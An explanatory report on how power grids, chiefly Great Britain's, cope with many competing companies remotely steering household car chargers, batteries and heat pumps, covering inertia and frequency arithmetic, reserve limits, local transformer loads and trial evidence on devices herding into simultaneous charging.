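# Keeping a power grid stable when many competing companies steer household batteries, cars and heating

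## How household devices came to be steered by many companies

Home batteries, electric cars, heat pumps and thermostats once came on when somebody in the house wanted them. Companies now control the timing of a growing number of them over the internet, so that they draw power when it is cheap or plentiful. An aggregator is a company whose software steers many customers' devices as one fleet, known as a virtual power plant (VPP). Several aggregators usually compete in one country, each working for its own customers and its own profit, and nobody controls their combined effect. But the devices all share one grid, which fails if too many of them change power at once, because generators have to produce electricity at the moment people use it. Keeping the grid stable takes both engineering and rules.

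### Frequency, diversity and the two operators

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators must match what customers use second by second. Frequency, the rate at which the alternating current cycles, shows whether they are keeping up. It is normally 50 cycles a second in Europe and Australia and 60 in North America, and it falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. The energy stored in the heavy spinning rotors of conventional power stations slows any change (engineers call this inertia), but only for seconds. If a large generator fails, something else has to make up the gap quickly. Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a study of car charging for Britain's system operator, uses the power cut of 9 August 2019 as its case study. That power cut hit more than a million British customers and disrupted over 500 rail services. No country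 pays for enough spare capacity to survive every conceivable failure, so British rules list the severe events that the grid must withstand without a power cut.

The system operator balances the whole grid. In Great Britain this is the National Energy System Operator (NESO). Network operators run the wires and transformers that serve a town or a street, and they have to keep cables from overheating and voltage within range. These two jobs can conflict. On a windy night, NESO may want households to use more electricity while the transformer on a particular road is already at capacity. The *Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026), from the British energy department DESNZ, reports that NESO has opened one of its services to customers who increase their demand, and has improved how it and the network operators report such conflicts to each other.

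Local networks are affordable only because household devices normally run at different times, a property called diversity. Sygensys gives figures for a typical British street, where one substation supplies about a hundred houses. Each house's main fuse allows up to 23 kW, but engineers planned for only 2 kW a house at the peak because ovens, kettles and showers rarely run at the same time. A home car charger draws 7 kW, and since not everyone charges at once, planners allow around 3.5 kW for each one. A hundred chargers would therefore add 350 kW to a network sized for 200 kW, or 700 kW if they all ran together.

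### One car, one evening

Suppose a driver gets home at six in the evening and plugs in an electric car. With no control, the car starts charging immediately, during the evening peak, and stops when the battery is full. Sygensys estimates that a typical British electric car uses about 2,500 kWh a year, or roughly 7 kWh a day, which takes about an hour on a 7 kW charger. If the driver leaves at half past seven the next morning, that hour of charging can happen at any time in the thirteen and a half hours the car is plugged in, and many parties have an interest in when it does.

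The driver wants the car ready in the morning, and can usually set a time and a charge level in an app, or override everything and charge at once. The carmaker's own app can also start and stop charging, and Sygensys expects some manufacturers and leasing firms to sell charging as part of a lease and to offer grid services too. The charger on the wall may have its own timer. Some houses also have a home energy system, a controller that manages power among the car, the heat pump, the solar panels and other large devices. Its first task is to keep the main fuse from blowing, so it has to react within fractions of a second and cannot wait for a distant server. Sygensys gives an example of how such a system might rank its tasks, from highest priority to lowest: protect the fuse, use the home's own solar power, follow the aggregator's instructions, follow the tariff, and limit what the house exports.

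The electricity supplier sets the price. Octopus Energy, a large British supplier, has advertised 7.5p per kWh for smart charging against a standard 26p, which saves a driver about £1.30 on a night's 7 kWh charge. The aggregator, which may be the supplier or a separate firm with its own contract, wants to control when the car charges so that it can sell that flexibility. The network operator wants to avoid overloading the street's transformer in the evening, and it may pay an aggregator to hold back car charging, or restrict it directly.

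When these controllers disagree, the car may start and stop charging repeatedly, as some early owners have found. The disagreement can also be commercial. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) reports that a working group of the British government and Ofgem, the energy regulator, lists duplicate claims over the same device or meter as one of its three immediate problems.

### What an aggregator sells

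The simplest way to earn money from the car is to charge it in cheap hours. Wholesale electricity in Great Britain has a separate price for every half-hour, called a settlement period, and the car's 7 kWh costs less at two in the morning than at six in the evening. The driver gets part of the saving through a lower rate and the company keeps the rest. Until recently, suppliers paid for most homes' electricity based on an assumed daily pattern, so they gained nothing when a customer moved consumption. But by mid-June 2026 more than 11.3 million British smart meters had moved to half-hourly settlement, and the rest should follow by May 2027. Since 2024, aggregators that are not suppliers have also been able to trade in the wholesale market.

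A second source of income is the system operator, which pays for power that can go up or down at its request. For most of these services it sets a minimum size far larger than one car can provide, which is much of the reason aggregators exist. A third source is the capacity market, in which the government pays in advance for power that will be available in a future winter. Consumer flexibility, including that of businesses, won agreements for 2.6 GW in the latest auction for delivery four years ahead.

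Aggregators also provide local services to network operators. *ev.energy*, a page by UK Power Networks, the network operator for London and the south-east, about one of its aggregators, lists 1,514 early instructions to turn down car charging between April 2023 and January 2024, covering 3,028 hours and 30 MWh. Each instruction averaged two hours and 20 kWh, equivalent to a couple of cars charging later. UK Power Networks has since tried sending price signals instead. Its *UK-first trial shows shifting EV charging can help manage renewable energy* describes more than 1,500 cars responding to these signals, some steered by Octopus Energy and others by ev.energy.

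Cheap hours matter more to households than the credits they receive for joining an aggregator's fleet. Energy Consumers Australia's *Why households adopt batteries and why many aren’t joining a VPP* (2026) analyses billing data showing that the median household in such a fleet receives about A$55 a quarter in credits, while over 60 per cent of its total saving comes from buying less electricity from the grid. In its *Electricity Markets Roadmap*, Britain's system operator, NESO, similarly expects most consumer flexibility to come through the wholesale market. NESO will therefore order only a small part of that flexibility itself and must predict the rest, which it will see as demand that moves with prices. To learn how to do this, it ran the CrowdFlex project with over 100,000 customers of the supplier OVO and the charging company Ohme, and used the results to build forecasting models for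 its control room.

### What the software does, and how much of it is AI

Aggregators describe their software in similar terms. Octopus Energy lists four steps: forecasting the inputs, setting the parameters, calculating the optimal behaviour and executing the instructions. Powernaut, which sells such software, emphasises the continuous correction that follows as conditions diverge from the forecast.

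The forecast for a home battery uses fairly ordinary data. Energize's *Axle VPP*, a guide for battery owners who sign up with the aggregator Axle Energy, lists the household's import and export prices, its recent consumption, the expected sunshine, and the battery's charge level, capacity and power rating. Axle's software uses these to make a new schedule every night. For cars, the unknowns depend more on people: when the car will arrive, how empty its battery will be, and when it will leave.

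To schedule one car's charging, the software divides the night into half-hours and chooses the energy *x*ₜ that the car takes in each half-hour *t*, when the price is *p*ₜ. It minimises the bill, the sum of *p*ₜ*x*ₜ, under two conditions. No *x*ₜ can exceed 3.5 kWh, which is what a 7 kW charger delivers in half an hour, and the total has to reach the driver's target by the ready time. The solution is to fill the cheapest half-hours first, so a car that needs 7 kWh charges only in the two cheapest half-hours of the night. Octopus Energy promises that the driver's ready time and charge level will always take priority over price, which in this model makes them conditions the schedule must meet, whatever the effect on the bill.

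A fleet of many thousands of cars needs a simpler method than planning for each car separately. Schoch (2024), a set of slides on Octopus's approach, describes software that groups cars with similar plug-in times, starting charge and charger size. The software simulates how these groups will behave and tests different trading strategies on the whole fleet, using a price signal to represent the market. Another module then turns the chosen plan into a schedule for each car, within that car's actual limits.

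Axle Energy's *What is the Axle VPP?* describes two ways to control a battery, either with a daily plan or with commands sent only during periods of grid stress, which typically last 30 to 60 minutes. When the system operator asks for help, with a target for the total volume, Kraken, the software platform behind Octopus's car tariff, re-optimises the fleet within minutes and sends the cars new schedules. Tesla leaves more of the work to equipment on the customer's premises. The local controller receives a signal, sometimes a day ahead, and re-plans the day around it.

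Most of the AI in this chain is used for forecasting. Machine learning predicts when cars will plug in, how much electricity a house will use and how sunny it will be, and a fairly conventional optimisation program turns those predictions into a schedule. Less commonly, a controller learns its switching rule by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Vendors' use of the term "AI" doesn't reliably show which method they mean. For example, Schoch's slides credit "Kraken's AI" with simulating the fleet, which is a forecasting task.

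There are also fewer control programs than companies, because some competitors use the same one. EDF, which competes with Octopus for British households, now uses Kraken to shift when its own customers' devices use electricity (Moran, 2025, *EDF customers can unlock energy savings with Kraken*). According to Kraken's *Building the largest EV VPP in the world* (2025), the platform can steer cars and charge points, home batteries, solar inverters, heat pumps, thermostats and storage heaters.

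### How many devices, and who steers them

The British government wants 10 to 12 GW of consumer-led flexibility by 2030, up from about 2.5 GW in 2023. DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) calls remote control of household devices key to that goal, and the government plans to require a licence for it from March 2028. New electric heating appliances will have to have smart functions from the end of 2027.

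Electric cars are the most numerous of these devices. The United Kingdom had 1,797,809 battery electric cars in use at the end of 2025, according to Transport and Energy (2026), a third more than a year before and just under 5 per cent of all cars. That total includes Northern Ireland, which belongs to a separate grid. There are fewer home batteries, but their number is growing. Renewable Energy Magazine's *Record number of UK households combining renewables* (2026) reports 40,000 certified installations in 2025 and another 36,000 in the first half of 2026. Installers also fitted over 60,000 certified heat pumps in 2025. None of these figures shows how many of the devices are steered by an aggregator.

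Australia had 454,753 home batteries at the end of 2025, according to the Clean Energy Council's *Record home battery surge charges up Australia’s biggest power station* (2026), and around 600,000 by June 2026, according to Renew Economy. Estimates of the share in an aggregator's fleet differ. The competition regulator, using market data from late 2025, estimates it at about 24 per cent. In three surveys that Energy Consumers Australia, a consumer body, ran between April 2025 and April 2026, only 4, 10 and 7 per cent of battery owners said theirs was in one. The consumer body attributes the gap partly to timing and partly to method. The regulator's figure seems more reliable. The latest survey reached 455 battery owners, so 7 per cent is about thirty people, and some owners may not know what they have joined, because around one in five households with solar panels or a battery moved into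 a home that already had the system.

At least three-quarters of Australian home batteries are not controlled by an aggregator. *Low virtual power plant uptake?* (Jones, 2026) points out that the Australian system operator's 2024 plan assumed 42 per cent of household energy devices would be coordinated by 2026–27. When a heatwave pushed up demand in early December 2026, aggregators used just over 7,000 batteries, a little over one per cent of the national stock. *More than 7,000 home batteries orchestrated to help meet demand peak* (Parkinson, 2026) described this as the biggest such deployment to date.

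Owners who stay out mostly say they do not know enough about how the fleets work (36 per cent) or fear losing control of the battery (29 per cent). Some have no choice, since the regulator found popular battery brands that worked with none of the aggregators it sampled. Other things still influence when a battery outside the fleets runs. Jones lists technical standards that bind every device, export limits from the network operator, and above all prices that vary through the day. Among Australian battery owners who know what kind of tariff they have, about 55 per cent are on a time-of-use tariff, which changes price at set hours, and a battery can follow that timetable on its own.

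## Working out how large a simultaneous change the grid can bear

When many devices change power together, the speed of the change matters as much as its size. Sygensys defines a step as a change within about ten seconds, too fast for anything except automatic equipment to counter. A ramp lasts minutes, which gives control-room staff time to bring in generators or batteries. An oscillation is a repeated swing up and down, as when a group of chargers keeps switching on and off. Sygensys warns that smart chargers produce sharper steps than older timers did. Smart chargers' clocks synchronise over the internet and usually agree to within a second, while clocks set by hand can be several minutes apart.

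### From cars to gigawatts

The size of a simultaneous change is the number of devices that change multiplied by the change in each one's power. If 225,000 home chargers start together at 7 kW each, they add about 1.6 GW of demand, the output of one of the two reactors at Hinkley Point C, the nuclear power station under construction in Somerset. A car with vehicle-to-grid equipment, which lets its battery discharge into the grid, can switch from charging at 7 kW to discharging at 7 kW. That is a change of 14 kW, so 112,500 of these cars switching together would have the same effect.

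How serious this is depends on how many electric cars there are. Sygensys took its numbers from the system operator's 2021 scenarios, which had between 12 and 26 million electric cars on British roads in 2035. If 2 per cent of those started charging at the same moment, the step would be between 1.7 and 3.6 GW. A 1.6 GW step, the size of a reactor, would take one in eight of today's 1.8 million battery cars, but fewer than one in a hundred if there were 26 million. One in eight would be a very strong coincidence, because if each car charged for an hour a day, spread evenly around the clock, only about 75,000 of today's cars would be charging at any moment, drawing roughly 0.5 GW.

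The follow-up study, National Grid ESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging* (2022), puts the theoretical maximum far higher, at over 200 GW in the late 2030s if every electric car charged at once. Ordinary unmanaged charging would peak at about 25 GW on weekday evenings, with one car in eight charging. British demand peaked at 31 GW in May 2026, though it goes higher in winter. Nobody expects car charging to reach 200 GW, but the difference between 200 GW and 25 GW shows how much diversity (cars charging at different times) reduces the peak.

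### From gigawatts to frequency

Inertia works because the rotors of power stations give up stored energy to cover a sudden shortfall, and they slow down as they do so. Stored energy depends on the square of the speed, so a 1 per cent fall in speed releases about 2 per cent of the energy. That is where the 2 in the formula for the initial rate of change comes from:

rate of change of frequency = ΔP × f₀ / (2 × E)

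Here ΔP is the sudden shortfall in gigawatts, f₀ is the normal frequency and E is the energy stored in spinning machines, in gigawatt-seconds. British engineers usually give E in gigavolt-ampere-seconds (GVA.s), which are interchangeable with gigawatt-seconds here.

On a 50 Hz grid with 120 GW-seconds of energy stored in its spinning machines, a sudden shortfall of 1.6 GW makes the frequency fall at 1.6 × 50 / (2 × 120), or 0.33 Hz per second. Working from the energy released gives the same rate. A fall to 49.5 Hz is 1 per cent, which releases 2 per cent of the stored energy, or 2.4 GW-seconds. The shortfall uses that up in 1.5 seconds, and half a hertz in 1.5 seconds is 0.33 Hz per second.

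The 120 GVA.s in this example was the minimum that NESO worked to from June 2024. When too few heavy generators are running, NESO pays for more to run, which is expensive. In May 2026 the regulator, Ofgem, agreed to let the minimum fall to 110 and then 102 GVA.s (*Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision*, 2026). NESO will trial lower inertia for at least ten weeks and review the results before the final cut. The new minimum may not be in force yet. Ofgem approved the previous cut in June 2023, and NESO took a year to complete it, partly because of unexpected oscillations on the grid that summer.

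The table applies the formula to all three minimums. The last two columns show how long frequency would take to fall from 50 to 49.2 Hz if nothing responded and it kept falling at its initial rate.

| Stored energy (GVA.s) | Rate after a 1.6 GW step (Hz/s) | Rate after a 3.6 GW step (Hz/s) | Seconds to 49.2 Hz, 1.6 GW | Seconds to 49.2 Hz, 3.6 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
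| 110 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 102 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

NESO used the same formula to arrive at 102 GVA.s. The largest single loss it plans for is 1,800 MW, and its *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) limits the resulting fall in frequency to 0.5 Hz per second. Staying within that limit requires 90 GVA.s of inertia after the loss. The failed generator takes about 12 GVA.s with it, so the grid needs 102 GVA.s beforehand. Faster changes are dangerous because many small generators have relays that shut them down if they seem to have lost their connection to the grid. A rapid change in frequency can trip those relays by mistake and deepen the shortfall.

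The formula can be rearranged to give the largest step that stays within the limit. Cars switching on don't remove any generators, so all 102 GVA.s of inertia remain, and the largest step is 2.04 GW, or about 290,000 chargers. But the limit covers only how fast frequency falls at first, and the grid still needs a way to stop the fall.

The formula also gives a rough size for an oscillation in frequency. If 57,000 chargers repeatedly switched on together for five seconds and then off for five seconds, total demand would swing by 400 MW, or 200 MW either side of its average. With 102 GVA.s stored, frequency would drop by about a quarter of a hertz during each burst of charging and recover during each pause, if no reserves acted. The same fleet would move frequency further with slower cycles because it would have longer to drift, although reserves would also have more time to respond.

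### What happens in the seconds that follow

Reserves have to supply the missing power before frequency falls too low. *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026), an independent check that Ofgem commissioned, explains that a grid does not strictly need spinning rotors, because any store of energy will do if it is large enough and responds quickly enough. Great Britain increasingly uses batteries, which NESO pays through a service called Dynamic Containment. In February 2025, NESO was buying around 2,000 MW of fast services of this type at a time, from about 5,000 MW on offer.

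Batteries can limit how far frequency falls after a sudden loss of power. In an early example from January 2021, a power link with France failed and Great Britain lost 900 MW, but frequency fell by only 0.25 Hz. Energy-Storage.news' *UK battery storage steps in to help* reports that a battery company's technology chief would normally have expected a dip of that size from a loss of about 300 MW.

British policy is to hold enough reserve to keep frequency between 49.2 and 50.5 Hz after any one large unit fails. The same reserve also covers sudden changes in car charging, though it isn't held for that purpose. If nothing else goes wrong, the grid should survive a sudden change of up to about 1.8 GW, or roughly 257,000 chargers switching together, at times when NESO is covering a loss that large. When the largest unit running is smaller, NESO needs less reserve, so the margin for cars shrinks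 too. Covering several failures at once would double NESO's spending on Dynamic Containment against low frequency, and in 2025 the market could not supply that much.

The cover is also weaker when a fault and a change in household devices happen together. Cars that are discharging into the grid disconnect automatically after a large enough disturbance, and British rules then keep them off for at least 20 seconds. If a 1,800 MW unit failed and 100,000 discharging cars disconnected with it, the shortfall would be 2.5 GW. With 90 GVA.s of inertia left, frequency would fall at about 0.7 Hz per second, well past the limit.

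A mass stop is also a problem because it raises frequency, and the upper limit of 50.5 Hz is closer to the normal 50 Hz than the lower limit of 49.2 Hz. If 225,000 chargers stopped together at seven in the morning, with 102 GVA.s of stored energy on the grid, then without any response frequency would reach 50.5 Hz in about 1.3 seconds.

If reserves are not enough, the operators have to cut demand. A gentle way is to lower the voltage slightly, which makes older appliances draw less power. This needs instructions from the control room, so it can help with a ramp but not with a step. It is also becoming less effective. NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026) reports that when network operators across Great Britain lowered voltage by 3 per cent in a test on 2 June 2026, demand fell by about 250 MW, or 1.1 per cent. Before 2008 operators expected a fall of 5 per cent. Car chargers will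 make it less effective still, since most of them draw the same power whatever the voltage.

When the grid's frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, relays automatically start cutting off whole districts as the last defence against a collapse of the whole grid. Bell doubts that this still works as designed, because a district with many solar panels or discharging cars also supplies power, so cutting it off removes some of the supply that the grid is short of.

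Great Britain last reached that point in the power cut of August 2019. A lightning strike triggered the loss of an offshore wind farm, a gas-fired power station and many small generators, totalling about 1.9 GW, when the system operator held about 1 GW of reserve. Most customers the relays cut off had power again within an hour, but the railways took longer to recover, and Ofgem attributed much of the wider disruption to other services' own safety systems and faulty back-up supplies.

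Sygensys calls its step of 1.7 to 3.6 GW significantly more severe than the 2019 event. That is fair for the upper end, which is almost twice the total loss in 2019. The lower end is slightly smaller than that loss, and NESO now holds more fast reserve than it did then. However, the 2019 losses came in stages over more than a minute, whereas cars could cause the whole step at once.

### Changes that operators already handle

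Some large changes in demand are routine. British demand can rise by 15 GW between six and nine in the morning, and on some days the steepest part reaches 10 GW an hour, or about 170 MW a minute. Demand can also jump by 1 GW within minutes when a televised football match breaks for half-time and people open fridges and switch on kettles. The largest such surge on record came during the 1990 World Cup. Control-room staff manage these changes because they know when to expect them and can have generators ready.

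Interconnectors, the undersea cables that link Great Britain to its neighbours, are a closer comparison because traders reschedule them when prices change. Three of them once ramped together, changing the flow by about 2,050 MW at up to 275 MW a minute, and frequency went just outside the operational limits of 49.8 to 50.2 Hz. This is a useful guide to when a ramp starts to cause trouble, though that also depends on what else is happening on the grid. Because of this risk, NESO limits how fast interconnector flows may change.

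If 225,000 cars started charging over ten minutes instead of ten seconds, they would add about 160 MW a minute, roughly the rate at which demand rises during the steepest part of a winter morning. Larger fleets would be harder to absorb. In the most extreme case that Sygensys considers, 20 GW of charging starts over ten minutes, even with a random delay for each car. Demand then climbs by 2 GW a minute, seven times the ramp rate of the interconnectors.

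Several ordinary changes can also add up. At four in the afternoon on 2 May 2026, frequency fell but stayed within the statutory limits. The energy minister, Shanks (2026), in *National Grid*, attributed the fall to a combination of factors, including a rapid rise in demand just as the interconnectors were supplying less. NESO made its largest forecasting error of the month, 5.2 GW, on the same day, according to its *May 2026 Monthly Reported Metrics Incentives Report* (2026). In June NESO reported that unexpected changes in power were increasingly pushing frequency outside the operational range, and it bought another 200 to 400 MW of Dynamic Containment while it looked for the cause. Both events show that the margin on a given afternoon can be smaller than the planning figures suggest, though neither is evidence against household devices.

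### The street needs its own sum

A change too small for NESO to notice can still overload a street. On the typical street described earlier, 29 cars charging at once would use all of the 200 kW that engineers planned for, leaving nothing for other appliances. The national limit is about 257,000 cars, so a fleet thousands of times too small to disturb the grid's frequency could still burn out a transformer.

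The national and street-level calculations also cover different lengths of time. Frequency falls within seconds, so the national limit depends on how many devices change at the same moment. A transformer or cable fails by overheating, which usually takes much longer, so the street's limit depends on how many devices run over the same hour or two. Spreading the start of charging over ten minutes makes the national change gradual but does almost nothing for the street, where every car is soon charging anyway. With starts spread this way, a four-hour cheap period beginning at half past midnight can be harmless to national frequency and still damage a local transformer or cable.

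The local calculation requires the transformer's rating, the existing demand at that hour and the number of chargers connected to the transformer. Each transformer needs its own calculation, because 2 per cent of the country's cars will not be spread evenly over its streets. In 2022 the second study for National Grid ESO found that other companies had few or no obligations to tell operators how many smart devices there were, or where they were.

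### How far to trust these numbers

All of these calculations assume that a certain number of devices move together, then show what would follow. They don't estimate how likely that is. Sygensys chose its 2 per cent as an illustration, because even a small share of a large fleet produces an alarming number. The company did not measure how many cars respond to the same signal, and the real share could be much lower or, after a software fault at a large aggregator, much higher.

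NESO calculates that, with 102 GVA.s of inertia and 200 MW more Dynamic Containment, frequency will fall below 49.2 Hz about once in 23 years. That figure is based on a list of possible failures of large units and combinations of them, so it does not cover household devices switching together. Bell recommended a separate investigation into smart tariffs that make many devices switch at the start of the same half-hour, and Ofgem repeated the recommendation when it approved the lower inertia minimum.

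Most of the arithmetic about cars comes from Project REV, which produced both of the 2022 studies. It deserves attention because it was the first work of its kind in Great Britain and because engineers from the system operator, a network operator and the National Physical Laboratory took part. NESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle charging (REV)* puts the cost at £350,000 and notes that the government drew heavily on the findings in a consultation on smart appliances. However, the risks came out of brainstorming sessions, and Sygensys states that some scenarios are extreme cases meant to show the range of outcomes rather than the most likely one. Sygensys also develops patented technology for making car charging more helpful to the grid, so it benefits if operators take the danger seriously. Both points are reasons to question the inputs, though not the multiplication, which anyone can check.

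REV took its number of cars from the system operator's 2021 and 2022 scenarios, so that is the first input to update from the newest edition. In the meantime, actual sales offer a rough check. There were 1.8 million battery cars at the end of 2025. The fleet would have to grow by about 21 per cent a year to reach 12 million ten years later, and by about 31 per cent a year to reach 26 million. It grew by a third in 2025. Growth usually slows as a market fills up, so 12 million looks plausible, while 26 million would need growth to stay close to the current pace for a decade.

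## Checking whether separately controlled devices do move together

Any estimate of a step in demand depends on how many devices are assumed to change power at once. Engineers call it herding when separately controlled devices respond to the same signal at the same time, so that their demand is no longer spread out over time. The evidence for herding varies in strength, from randomised trials to a single graph.

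Evidence that separately controlled devices move together should come from measurements of real devices, because a model's results depend on its builder's assumptions. It should include a comparison group, to show what the devices would have done anyway. It should also cover devices controlled by more than one company, because one company's software can make its whole fleet move together. Finally, the readings should be frequent enough to show whether devices respond at the same moment. A smart meter that records a total every half-hour gives almost the same reading whether a thousand cars start charging within one second or within five minutes.

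### Fleets that move on command

The best-designed evidence comes from NESO's CrowdFlex trials. The *CrowdFlex report* (2025) covers July to September 2025, when 33,060 car owners took part, about two-thirds of them customers of the charging company Ohme and the rest customers of the supplier OVO. The companies' software made cars charge more on 40 occasions and less on 20, for between half an hour and two hours each time. Each company also kept two groups that received no payments, and split customers between them at random. The software steered one group's cars during these events. It left the other group out of the events but kept scheduling their charging around wholesale prices as usual. The difference in charging between the two groups is the effect of the command alone.

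At OVO, unsteered cars drew 27 per cent less power than steered cars when NESO wanted more demand, and 31 per cent more when it wanted less. The corresponding figures at Ohme were 9 and 92 per cent. The 92 per cent is high only because few cars charge when NESO wants less demand. Unsteered cars then drew 0.164 kW each on average, and steered cars 0.085 kW. Ohme also discarded more than half of its comparison cars because of mismatches in their data, so OVO's results are more reliable.

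The trial also paid some owners to plug in more often, which gave the software more cars to control. During events that called for more demand, the cars whose owners OVO paid each drew on average between 0.20 and 0.32 kW more than the cars left out. This is a small fraction of the 7 kW a charger can supply, because at any moment most cars are away, unplugged or full. If all 1.8 million battery cars in the United Kingdom responded as OVO's did, demand would rise by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 GW. A change of 1.6 GW would take between five and eight million cars.

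An older CrowdFlex result is much higher. NESO's *CrowdFlex* (2021) describes a day in May 2020 when Octopus Energy invited customers to use as much electricity as they could in a cheap two-hour period. Households on time-of-use tariffs, mostly car owners, raised their demand by 5.8 kW each, close to the full power of a home car charger. Much of the gap arises because that average covers only the 1,546 households that visibly responded, out of 2,470 invited. Averaged over everyone invited, the increase was about 3.6 kW. These customers also had three days' notice, and many seem to have put off charging until then, because their total use that day rose by 60 to 72 per cent. NESO thought a response of this size might be repeatable every other day at most. For an ordinary event, 0.2 to 0.3 kW is therefore the better guide, since the 5.8 kW comes from a rare occasion when owners were waiting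 for the same cheap hours.

In the summer trial, the fleets of two separate companies, OVO and Ohme, moved in the same direction in the same half-hours because NESO asked both companies to do so. This is good evidence that a shared signal can move separate fleets together, but it doesn't show what the fleets would do without such a request.

Companies' payment records are a less reliable source than a comparison group. Payment usually depends on a baseline, an estimate from recent days of what each home would have used. NESO's *CrowdFlex* (2025) summarises three trials in which OVO asked roughly 107,000 households to change their use. Homes whose use changed in the wrong direction were counted as zero. If, by chance, one home used 1 kWh more than its baseline during an event and another used 1 kWh less, the records would show 1 kWh of extra demand even though the total had not changed. When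 NESO checked the winter records against the comparison group, it found that the records overstated increases in demand by a factor of 3.6 and cuts by a factor of 8.2. For OVO's paid cars in summer 2025, the baseline overstated the extra demand by only 8 to 13 per cent.

### When the event ends

If a fleet stops charging for an hour, the cars still need the energy, and they may all start again together afterwards. NESO found little of this rebound in CrowdFlex. Among the OVO households that responded to messages, it measured shifts of 1 to 5 per cent per half-hour around the events, many of them too small to tell from chance. Some households also kept their demand up or down, whichever the event called for, for a few hours after it finished. NESO had expected households mostly to shift demand to other times, and it warns that demand may have moved to other days in amounts too small to detect.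 NESO's *Ofgem Strategic Innovation Fund CrowdFlex Closure Report* (2026) also leaves the question open, because the response was too small relative to normal demand to tell how much of it was new or lost consumption. For automated cars, NESO found no sign that charging fell before an event that called for more of it, but some reduction afterwards, smaller than the increase during the event.

The summer car trial was a weak test of a mass restart, though. The events that cut demand began between six and eight in the morning or between five and eight in the evening, when the software already avoids charging. OVO's cars drew about 0.12 kW each during the events, as if fewer than two in a hundred were charging, so there was hardly any charging to postpone. Cutting demand in the middle of the night, when the fleet is busy charging, would be a harder test.

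Heating could rebound more strongly, because a house that has cooled for two hours needs extra heat to recover. CrowdFlex provides little evidence on this, because nearly all the Octopus customers in the 2021 analysis heated with gas, and too few had electric heating for NESO to draw reliable conclusions. EQUINOX, a trial of heat pumps over three winters, is better suited to the question. In its second winter, according to National Grid (2025), the network operator behind it, more than 1,000 homes turned their heating down for two hours at a time, starting at 4, 5 or 6 pm. Some households did this by hand, and the supplier's software did it for others.

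The time to watch is the end of those events, at six, seven or eight o'clock, when household demand is still high. Software can turn the heating back up in every home in a group at once, whereas people do it at slightly different times. This will matter more as the number of heat pumps grows. National Grid cites a NESO forecast that yearly installations will rise from 95,000 in 2024 to more than 1.1 million by 2035.

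### A new peak at one in the morning

The most direct evidence on herding comes from a project led by Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks (SSEN), the network operator for the north of Scotland and central southern England. In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues recorded real charging by 96 households with electric cars, then simulated its effect on a neighbourhood. Each household had its own supplier, typically with a cheap period from 23:30 to 05:30, and one aggregator, ev.energy, scheduled all the cars to charge as cheaply as possible. The charging was "uncoordinated" in the sense that the aggregator received no information about the load on the local network.

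The households lived in different places, so the researchers fed their recorded charging into real-time computer simulations of two local networks, a semi-urban one with 120 homes and an urban one with 205. Homes without cars had the same ordinary demand in every run, so any difference came from the cars. The researchers varied the share of homes with a car from 10 to 80 per cent, the size of the transformer, and whether the cars were near the transformer, far from it or scattered at random.

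With cars in 10 to 20 per cent of homes, charging spread through the cheap hours and changed little. Above 20 per cent, a distinct peak formed around 01:00. It was about as high as the usual evening peak between 20 and 30 per cent, and always higher above 30 per cent. It reached up to 2.4 times the evening peak on the semi-urban network with a small transformer (100 kVA, or roughly 100 kW), and up to 4 times in every other case. Voltage also dipped in the early morning and became less even across the three live wires that a neighbourhood's homes are divided between. Where the cars were on the network made almost no difference, so the researchers attributed the peak to timing. Network operators size local equipment for the evening peak, so a higher one at night could overload it.

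The simulation combined recorded car charging with simulated transformers. The threshold was 30 per cent in all twelve combinations of network, transformer and car position, and Samende and colleagues suggest from this that herding could be a universal concern. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every combination used the same recorded charging and a bigger transformer does not change how much power the homes draw. If the runs went up in steps of ten percentage points, as the results suggest, crossings at 21 per cent and 30 per cent would both appear as 30. At 80 per cent, the urban network needed 164 cars, so the simulation must have used some households' data more than once, which makes the cars more alike than they would be on a real street.

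The trial's most important limitation is that it had only one aggregator. The cheap period began at 23:30 but the peak came around 01:00, which Samende and colleagues link to the lowest prices in the aggregator's own tariff signal. Cars following the retail tariff would have started charging at 23:30. The peak may therefore have come from one program scheduling all its cars for the same hour, which one company can fix by changing its software. Competing aggregators would each have to spread out their own cars' charging without seeing when other companies' cars charge.

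### How far the 30 per cent threshold carries

A rough check against other measurements shows that the threshold is plausible, provided that most of the plugged-in cars charge in the same hour. In the 2021 CrowdFlex analysis, homes on a flat tariff drew an average of about 1.1 kW each in the evening. OVO's comparison homes drew about 0.4 kW in the winter hours when NESO wanted more demand, which is used here as an estimate of night demand. At those rates, 120 homes draw 132 kW in the evening and 48 kW at night. If 30 per cent of the homes have a car, 12 of the 36 cars would have to charge at once to add the 84 kW that brings night demand up to the evening level. Cars in the CrowdFlex comparison groups plugged in about two and a half to three and a half times a week, so 13 to 18 of the 36 would be plugged in on a typical night.

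The fourfold peak is harder to reproduce. With cars in 80 per cent of the homes, 69 of the 96 cars would have to charge together, but only 34 to 48 would normally plug in on one night. Either the simulated homes used much less than 1.1 kW in the evening, or the trial's cars charged more often than most. The smaller peak, 2.4 times the evening one, needs about 38 cars charging together, which is within the normal range.

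NESO's *CrowdFlex Report* (2025) gives different results for a larger fleet. In the winter of 2024–25, Ohme kept a comparison group of more than 2,200 cars whose owners received no payments or messages. Ohme's customers buy electricity from many suppliers, so their cars follow many tariffs. The table shows the average power per car in that group during the hours of NESO's events, and the share of cars that would have to be charging at 7 kW each to produce that average.

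| Time of day | During events calling for more demand (kW per car) | During events calling for less (kW per car) | Share of cars charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:00–03:00 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 15% |
| 03:00–07:00 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 7% |
| 07:00–11:00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 11:00–15:00 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2% |
| 15:00–19:00 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 3% |
| 19:00–23:00 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 6% |

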